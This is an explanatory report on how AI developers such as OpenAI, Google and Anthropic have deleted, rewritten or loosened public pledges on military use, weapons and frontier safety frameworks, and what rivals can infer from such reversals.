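# How AI companies have reversed public pledges, and what rivals can infer

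## What company AI pledges are and how they can be undone

A public pledge is a published statement that a company will or will not do something, which the company can change on its own. Some developers of advanced AI have pledged never to build certain products, and others to keep their models from certain customers. Most of the large developers have pledged to test new models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any they cannot make safe. Since 2024, several companies have changed their pledges to leave themselves less constrained. Such a change is a reversal, whether the company deletes the pledge, rewrites it, makes it depend on what competitors do, or fails to keep it.

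Reversals matter most to those who have acted on the promise. A rival, whether a company or a government, may have to decide whether to hold back a model partly because someone else has promised to do the same. Both sides gain some safety if the promise holds, but if it is broken, the rival has held back for nothing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a similar position in late 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said that it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said this put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its leaders proposed common standards but did not say how they would be enforced.

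Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. A public pledge is evidence of willingness. Its strength as evidence depends first on where the company wrote the pledge and what it would take to change it.

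### Where companies write their pledges

The least binding place to publish a pledge is a principles page, a short statement of values on a company's website. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons appeared on such a page until 2025. Management can change the page at any time without notice, and doing so carries little legal risk. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the agency was already active in rulemaking and enforcement. A company that claims to follow a rule while breaking it may therefore run some risk, but one that openly drops the rule is much harder to accuse of deception.

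A usage policy sets the rules for what customers may do with a company's models. OpenAI's included a ban on military use until January 2024. The company alone writes these rules, but they are part of its contract with customers, which gives it a reason to announce changes in advance. Anthropic revised its usage policy on 8 October 2026, and Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reported that a new rule would take effect on 12 November, five weeks later. That notice gives customers time to make any changes they may need to make. A rival is not a party to the contract, and a customer who has just gained a permission has no reason to sue over it.

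Governments have also gathered pledges from many companies into joint declarations. At the White House in July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. As the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets them out, the companies undertook to:

- attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and let outsiders do so too;
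- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and pictures;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

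None of the eight White House commitments is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI as joining in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. For the companies that signed in July 2023, commitments that mention particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. For the September signers, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model.

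The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The declaration contains no clause on amendment, withdrawal or penalties. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that it also lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang and colleagues add that the rescission of the Biden administration's executive order on AI did not undo the commitments that administration had collected.

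The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, go further. The first sixteen signers included all seven companies from the July 2023 round at the White House, and Cohere and IBM from the September round. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. The signers agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", a point the UK government stressed in its press release.

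A company cannot rewrite a joint declaration alone, the way it can rewrite its own principles page. But the strongest promise made in Seoul depends on a document that each company can amend by itself. In the copy held by AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) states that the signers' approaches "may evolve in the future" so long as they publish their reasons. Each company also sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

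### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation, first proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, all from companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung.

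The mechanism is a chain of if-then rules. The company names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability that requires stronger safeguards. It then tests its models. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies those safeguards, or stops if they are not ready.

OpenAI's rules for biology set two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A "High" model can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI pledges not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The "Critical" threshold includes a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI is supposed to have safeguards in place while developing such a model, whether or not it plans a release, and to halt further development until it has specified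 safeguards that would meet the "Critical" standard.

A model reached the upper threshold in 2026, though in cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards were due. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that a model named Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the threshold, and that its new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%. Whether the rewrite tightened or loosened the rules, its timing shows a weakness in the framework's design, because the company writes the rules it must follow, and they are most burdensome just when a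 model reaches a threshold.

It also judges whether it has met them. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions, including the decision to accept whatever risk remains. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting deployment in nine. All twelve had provisions for updating the framework itself. The procedures differ a good deal in who has to agree:

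| Company | Who decides on a change | Timing and publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body | New text public before it takes effect, with a change log |
| OpenAI | Internal Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | Review at least once a year |
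| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version | Update at least once a year |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews | Discussion every six months; publication on adoption, "where appropriate" |
| G42 | Governance board proposes; executive committee approves | External review every year |

Lawmakers have begun to give these documents legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its own framework may break the law. A company that changes its framework need only publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but largely lets the company decide how strict its rules are. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is somewhat stricter. Signatories agree to keep their frameworks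 "at least state-of-the-art", log how and why they changed them, and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days.

A company may also have some choice over which document it is legally bound to follow. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its RSP, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. If Calvin is right, and regulators enforce the compliance framework rather than the RSP, Anthropic could loosen the better-known RSP with few legal consequences.

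### Four ways of undoing a pledge

The simplest way for a company to undo a pledge is to delete it, as OpenAI did with its ban on military use. Anyone who kept a copy of the old page can see what was removed.

A competitor clause keeps the promise in place but lets the company loosen its safeguards, or not adopt them, because of what other developers do. Google DeepMind, for instance, may count its security as adequate if it matches the level applied to "other models with similar capabilities". A rival cannot tell how strict such a framework is without knowing what other developers do.

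A company can also replace the whole policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped its earlier pause commitment. Replacement is harder to follow than deletion because so much changes at once. Anthropic's list of versions (Anthropic, 2026) includes a redline, a marked-up comparison with the previous text, for each of the three revisions after 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself. Anthropic did publish its reasoning for 3.0.

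A pledge lapses when the company leaves the text in place but fails to do what it promised. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

### How reversible a pledge is

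How easily a company can reverse a pledge depends on what it would lose by doing so, how fast it can make the change, and how much warning others get.

Reversing a pledge can bring legal penalties, drive away customers and staff, and take effort to get approved inside the company. Outsiders can look up a dollar figure for only some of this. A company gains from a reversal when the burden it sheds by dropping the pledge is greater than the harm and effort the change involves. A pledge that takes no sacrifice to keep may last for years, and rivals can infer little from that. A company has a strong reason to drop a pledge that requires a fifth more computing power or delays a product while competitors sell theirs.

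Anthropic took almost thirteen months to get from version 1.0 of the RSP to version 2.0, but in 2026 it issued versions 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 within 91 days. Although most of those changes were small, the dates suggest that a formal amendment procedure need not slow a company down by more than a few weeks.

Warning is the number of days between outsiders learning of a change and the change taking effect. For Anthropic's usage policy in October 2026, it was 35. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, it could have been one, since the company promised only to publish before the change took effect. It is zero for Microsoft, which publishes changes when it adopts them. Under SB 53 it can be negative, because a company has 30 days after a modification to publish it, and outsiders may never learn of a lapse. A rival should compare the warning with the time it would need to change course itself, since five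 weeks' notice is little help to a company that would need six months to restart a shelved programme.

### Telling a reversal from a clarification

Only some amendments to a pledge are reversals, and the company's own description is a poor guide to which ones. Comparing the old and new texts is a better test. If the new text permits an action that the old text ruled out, the company has weakened the pledge with respect to that action. If the new text rules out an action that was previously permitted, the company has strengthened it. If the same actions are permitted as before, the edit is a clarification.

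The history of the RSP has examples of each. Version 3.1 specified that a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress referred to progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, and it probably was one, though it would have changed the obligations of a company that had been working on the other reading. Version 3.2 strengthened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Version 2.2 amended a footnote so that the security standard for more dangerous models no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called that revision minor, but it narrowed the range of threats the company had to defend against.

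A single revision can tighten some rules and loosen others, because a policy covers many different actions and companies revise its rules together. Yeniçağ's *Anthropic’ten radikal adım* reported that Anthropic's usage policy of October 2026 extended its weapons rules to control software for weapon systems, including drones, and banned tracking people without their consent. The same revision relaxed a general restriction on personalised voter targeting. Asking whether the policy as a whole became stricter makes little sense, because an arms-control official and an election regulator would give different answers, and each would be right about the rule that concerned them.

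Mixed changes can also follow a lapse. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It responded by clarifying how it defined the interval and lengthening it to six months. The company argued, plausibly, that rushing makes the tests worse, but the new rule also allowed longer gaps between evaluations than the old one had.

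Even with a careful record of changes, readers still have to work out whether a pledge was weakened. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives safety goals that the company has "completed or meaningfully modified". One goal, on finding ways around Anthropic's own safeguards, left the roadmap in October 2026 because the company had met it almost three months early. A goal could also leave because Anthropic had weakened it, and a rival would have to open the entry to find out. Similarly, Anthropic said version 3.3 of the RSP revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but that wording alone does not show whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach.

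## Deleting a prohibition: OpenAI's military ban and Google's weapons pledge

OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, and Google deleted its pledge not to build AI for weapons almost thirteen months later. Both companies have since agreed to let the US military use their models for classified work. Google's pledge had ruled out only certain products, not military use as a whole, so Google could always have taken on some of the defence work that OpenAI's ban prohibited.

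### What OpenAI banned, and when

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited any "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* said this appeared to rule out official use by any army, even for work far from combat. Because the policy named military work explicitly, a military customer could hardly have relied on a narrower reading, though the wording about physical harm left room to argue that low-risk tasks, such as filling in purchase orders, were allowed.

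The ban was probably less than a year old when OpenAI removed it. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to 2021, and no entry before 15 February 2023 mentions the military. On that date, OpenAI merged its earlier rules into a single policy with more specific guidance on high-risk industries. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) from the same date prohibits activity with a high risk of physical harm but gives no examples. The copy may have lost them, or OpenAI may have added them later without an entry in the changelog. The ban was in place at some point in 2023, because The Intercept reported that year that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce it. If the ban dates from February, it lasted just under eleven months.

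### How the deletion came to light

The new policy dropped the words "military and warfare". It told customers not to use OpenAI's service to "harm yourself or others", and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Independent quoted another addition, which gave customers "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit" as long as they obeyed the law and did no harm.

The rule on weapons was at least as strict as before, and perhaps stricter, because it now mentioned using them as well as developing them. But the change reversed the ban on all other military work, so a military customer could now use ChatGPT for tasks that didn't involve weapons, injury or destruction.

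OpenAI gave no warning before deleting its military ban. In the changelog, the company described the January 2024 update as making the policy clearer and adding guidance for particular services, without mentioning the military. The Intercept noticed the deletion within days.

The deleted phrase would have been easy to overlook because so much of the page changed at once. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, recorded the same rewrite for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. Bai described OpenAI's new universal rules as the existing restrictions, rephrased and with added examples, and did not mention that the military ban was gone.

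### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply. "Don't harm others", he argued, was broad but easy to grasp. He declined to say whether that rule covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

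In a later email, Felix said more specifically that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, citing a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict published a fuller version of the statement, in which OpenAI said it was already working with DARPA on ways to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. The company said it had not been clear whether the old rule on "military" use would have allowed this work.

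OpenAI's objection to the old rule was reasonable, since protecting the software that runs power stations is far from warfare, even if the Pentagon pays for it. But OpenAI could have removed the doubt by adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity, and it deleted the whole prohibition. It also replaced a term that most people would understand with one whose scope its own spokesperson would not define. Because the work with DARPA was already under way, OpenAI must have either read its ban narrowly or been willing to act before settling what the ban meant.

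Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the old policy had clearly disallowed military work, whereas the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. Much military activity is legal, so a customer could lawfully do most of what the old policy had banned. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the remaining language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it.

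Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology and member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, predicted more specifically that moving from "military and warfare" to "weapons" could let OpenAI support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control, while claiming to have nothing to do with the weapon itself. She thought such a claim would be disingenuous.

The deletion probably changed little at first, and it mainly affected what OpenAI could openly sell. According to The Intercept, some US military personnel appeared to be using custom versions of ChatGPT to speed up their paperwork while the ban was in force.

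### OpenAI's defence work after the deletion

OpenAI's early government projects were consistent with its explanation. In a later statement of its approach to national security, OpenAI cited the DARPA work, the use of ChatGPT to reduce administrative work at the US Agency for International Development, and research with Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of which involved weapons.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced broader contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or military decision-making, for purposes ranging from logistics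 and intelligence to "warfighting". The contracts also scheduled them to give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks of coming models, according to a passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute.

OpenAI's policy before 2024 would have ruled out almost all of this contract. It is harder to judge whether the contract also broke the surviving ban on weapons, because "warfighting" could cover anything from planning supplies to choosing targets, and the Pentagon heavily redacted many of the documents.

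In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* reports that the military could use the models for all lawful purposes, and that OpenAI signed hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* lists three uses that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said were ruled out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

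The contract terms that OpenAI described are narrower than Altman's red line on weapons. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes department policy. OpenAI's decision to run the models only in the cloud, and not on devices such as drones, is a firmer safeguard. It rules out using the models in a drone that has to work without a connection, but an officer could still use them to choose targets from a desk.

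OpenAI tightened some terms within days. Language added on 2 March rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). (The title uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) OpenAI also said that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. But The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so outsiders could not check these assurances against the full text.

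A dispute over one clause shows why the full text matters. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract that sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a military request. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with the same number. OpenAI says that the text containing the clause was an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract leaves it out. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the text was the signed contract, but hours later told it to disregard the confirmation. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, but in both the Pentagon asked for the clause.

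### A second, larger change

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its national security partnerships. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, and decisions to use force without "appropriate human judgment and accountability". But OpenAI states that the principles do not categorically exclude targeting or offensive military operations.

Under OpenAI's definition, appropriate human judgment requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including what type of target the system may engage, for how long and over what area. A person does not have to approve each action, so a weapon that picked individual targets within limits set by a commander could meet the standard if OpenAI judged the human control sufficient. Systems that automate much of the targeting call for "heightened scrutiny".

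This goes well beyond what OpenAI said it allowed in January 2024, when Felix told reporters that the military could not use its technology to develop or use weapons. Suchman had expected OpenAI to eventually support the systems around a weapon, but the 2026 principles do not rule out work on targeting itself.

The OpenAI usage policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 still prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use". It also prohibits national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them. This makes the policy stricter for ordinary customers than it was after the 2024 rewrite, because even harmless national security work now needs approval. But another section lets OpenAI grant selected partners exceptions to "certain restrictions", and gives national security as an example. OpenAI does not list which restrictions it is willing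 to waive, so the weapons ban may not fully apply to an approved military partner.

OpenAI was more open about this change than about the deletion. Its changelog entry of 21 October mentioned the national security principles and the approval requirement, and customers had 30 days before the new rules took effect.

Sales continued to grow. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 31 August that the Pentagon had added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work after months of security testing. In November, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) described an exercise in which NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help. OpenAI had given cybersecurity as its example of harmless defence work in 2024, and was now providing it to the entire alliance.

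### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google made its weapons pledge in 2018, after staff revolted over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project, as Tom's Hardware recounts, and Google let the contract lapse. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme.

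Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then set out principles for the company's use of AI. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) describes, from screenshots, a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where a technology merely carried a risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Pichai's promises on weapons and surveillance were less qualified. According to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons designed to hurt people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

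These promises did not rule out military customers. Google could have sold the Pentagon translation software or network defense tools, since neither is a weapon or a means of abusive surveillance.

Google removed the whole passage on 4 February 2025. It replaced the old principles with three broad aims, which it calls bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes the new promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Google also promised in the accompanying post, *Responsible AI*, to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and to assess whether the benefits of particular work substantially outweigh its risks.

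This last test resembles the one Google had already applied to risky technologies in general. With the list gone, the test also covers weapons and surveillance, so Google now weighs work it would once have refused outright. Its promise of human oversight is also much weaker than the promise it replaced, because oversight governs how Google carries out a project, not whether Google takes it on.

Google's pledge changed more on weapons than on surveillance. International law permits many weapons if armies use them within the laws of war, so a promise to respect it excludes far less than a promise to build no weapons. On surveillance, the old standard of internationally accepted norms was already close to the new one of international law and human rights. But Google dropped the explicit mention of surveillance, which had made the promise easy to cite against the company.

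Unlike OpenAI, Google announced that it was changing its principles. Its post lists the three new aims but does not mention the deleted passage. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*, noted that the press had spotted the change even though Google had not highlighted it. Some outlets reported it the same day. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a Google spokesperson referred the agency to the post. Reporters found the change quickly partly because the pledge was well known, and those who remembered Project Maven knew what to look for.

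### Should democracies lead?

James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the post. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published common principles for it. Their main argument was that countries are competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead, guided by "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". They therefore wanted companies and governments that share those values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

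This is a serious argument for dropping the weapons pledge. If authoritarian states are going to build AI weapons anyway, a company that refuses to help democratic states may leave those democracies weaker without making the world any less armed. The harm depends on how easily they can find another supplier. The Pentagon found one for Project Maven, which suggests that Google's refusal neither stopped the work nor did lasting damage to American defence. If only two or three companies could supply what the military wanted, a refusal would do more to hinder the work and more to weaken the country's defence.

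The argument is a weaker justification for deleting the surveillance pledge. A government that respects human rights does not need surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, so Google could have kept that pledge and still helped democracies to lead.

Critics had raised a human rights objection when OpenAI changed its policy a year earlier. Myers West pointed to the use of AI systems in the targeting of civilians in Gaza, and Khlaaf argued that biased and inaccurate models would lead to more civilian casualties. If Khlaaf is right, it makes little difference to civilians whether the army using the models answers to voters. Manyika and Hassabis promised to respect human rights and weigh benefits against harms, but did not address that risk directly. After the 2025 contracts became public, Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher on AI and war at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle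 that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

In its 2026 principles, OpenAI extended the argument about democracies. It accepted that some protective uses of AI involve force and intrusions on privacy, and held that these decisions belong to governments that are accountable to the public and follow the rule of law. Unlike Manyika and Hassabis, OpenAI thus offered a reason for a company to give up its veto. That reason is only as strong as the public oversight, though, and OpenAI conceded that legal and oversight frameworks may be underdeveloped. In late April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Congress was far from passing rules on military AI.

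### Google's defence work after the deletion

Google won its share of the Pentagon's prototype contracts five months after it deleted the pledge. In April 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models in classified settings. A source told Axios that the agreement covers "all lawful use", and it is reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's.

More than 600 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai to reject the classified deal because they thought rejecting it was the only way to prevent misuse. Far more had signed the earlier petition against Project Maven, and this time Google went ahead with the deal. Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the staff's leverage now appeared limited.

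Google has not given up every limit. A spokeswoman quoted in Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* said the company remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". On weapons, this statement is weaker than the 2018 pledge because it covers only autonomous ones and accepts even those if a human oversees them.

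Google also left a $100 million programme to develop drone swarms. The technology would have turned spoken commands into digital instructions for coordinating autonomous drones. Google cited a lack of resources, but Tom's Hardware, citing records seen by Bloomberg, reported that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. If so, Google's staff were still turning down some weapons-related work more than a year after Google dropped its pledge. Outsiders could not have relied on such refusals, because Google never publicly promised to stay out of these programmes and did not give ethics as its reason for leaving.

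On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology in classified systems. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that his department had published almost nothing about the terms. Google has not restored the list. In its report on responsible AI, Google (2026) said that the principles as updated in 2025 continued to guide its work.

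### What the old rules would have forbidden

Some defence contracts since 2024 did not break a promise. The table shows how each company's old wording applies to the kinds of work that followed.

| Type of work | OpenAI's policy before January 2024 | Google's 2018 pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Office work for the armed forces | Forbidden on a plain reading | Allowed |
| Cyber defence for a military customer | Unclear, according to OpenAI | Allowed |
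| Analysis of military intelligence | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the surveillance violated accepted norms |
| Help with choosing targets | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Control software for armed drones | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A contract for all lawful uses | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless it excluded weapons and abusive surveillance |

Google's entry for targeting is uncertain because software that picks out a target in drone footage may not be a weapon. Staff who had protested against Project Maven surely expected the pledge to rule out similar work, but Google's lawyers could have argued that the wording covered only the weapon that fires.

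OpenAI's deletion of its military ban most immediately affected routine work, such as the product that the Pentagon approved in August 2026. Google could have done such work under its old pledge, and could probably have signed parts of its 2025 prototype contract too. But the pledge would have required an exception for weapons in the 2026 agreement, which allows all lawful uses, because building and using weapons is often lawful.

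### Other developers

Most of the leading American developers moved towards military work in the same period, though not all of them deleted a rule to do so. Meta opened Llama, its family of downloadable models, to US national security users in 2024. That November, Fortune (2024) still described much of the military's work with generative AI as small-scale projects and tests. Anthropic made exceptions to its restrictions for selected government customers. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Google, OpenAI to Lead Development of AI Agents for Department of Defense* reported that Anthropic's Claude models were in use on classified networks through Palantir by July 2025. Anthropic won a prototype contract with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's and Google's, so a company could do business with the Pentagon in 2025 without dropping all its restrictions. By February 2026 the Pentagon was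 demanding permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic's refusal led to its dispute with the government.

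## Clauses that loosen safeguards when competitors do

A company does not need to delete a pledge that already sets out when the company may stop following it. Several frontier safety frameworks do this with a competitor clause. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks. At least six compared their models with competitors' models, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

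The clauses rest on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack would be 1% without AI, and a new model would raise it to 3%. Compared with a world without AI, the model adds two percentage points. If a competitor's model has already raised the chance to 2.9%, the new model adds only a tenth of a point, even though its capabilities are the same.

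Companies have good reason to think about marginal risk, because catastrophes are rare and it is usually easier to estimate the risk a model adds than the total risk. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so competitors' new releases don't affect the baseline. If the baseline is instead the best model a competitor currently offers, it rises with every release, and a company's own model can become less of a concern without the company doing anything to make it safer.

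### From an emergency exception to a general one

Anthropic's original RSP, published in September 2023, had a narrow competitor clause. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. AI also had to be useful in stopping that actor, and Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

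Version 2.0, published in October 2024, set a much weaker condition for loosening safeguards. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reason was that its own models would then add little risk. It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

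The exception's purpose had changed as well as its breadth. In 2023 Anthropic would have loosened its rules to help defend against a dangerous developer. From 2024 it could loosen them if following them no longer did much good, whether or not any developer had bad intentions. It also no longer had to consult the government first, though it did have to lobby it. This was a reversal, although Anthropic had not yet loosened any safeguards.

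The broader clause survived the revision of May 2025. It lasted until Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026.

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, did not mention competitors' models as a reason to change safeguards. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, has a section called "Marginal risk". It applies if another company develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. As Williams and colleagues quote it, OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only if it:

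- can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened;
- judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". That is correct, but a rival's release would not be enough by itself.

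But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met every condition. It doesn't quantify a "meaningful" increase or specify how much more protective its safeguards must be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets a high bar for severe harm, defining it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An adjustment that led to many smaller harms could therefore still satisfy the clause.

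It is also unclear whether the clause covers OpenAI's promise to halt development at the "Critical" level. OpenAI lists the halt among its safeguard guidelines, so it could argue that the clause lets it keep training a "Critical" model after a competitor has trained one.

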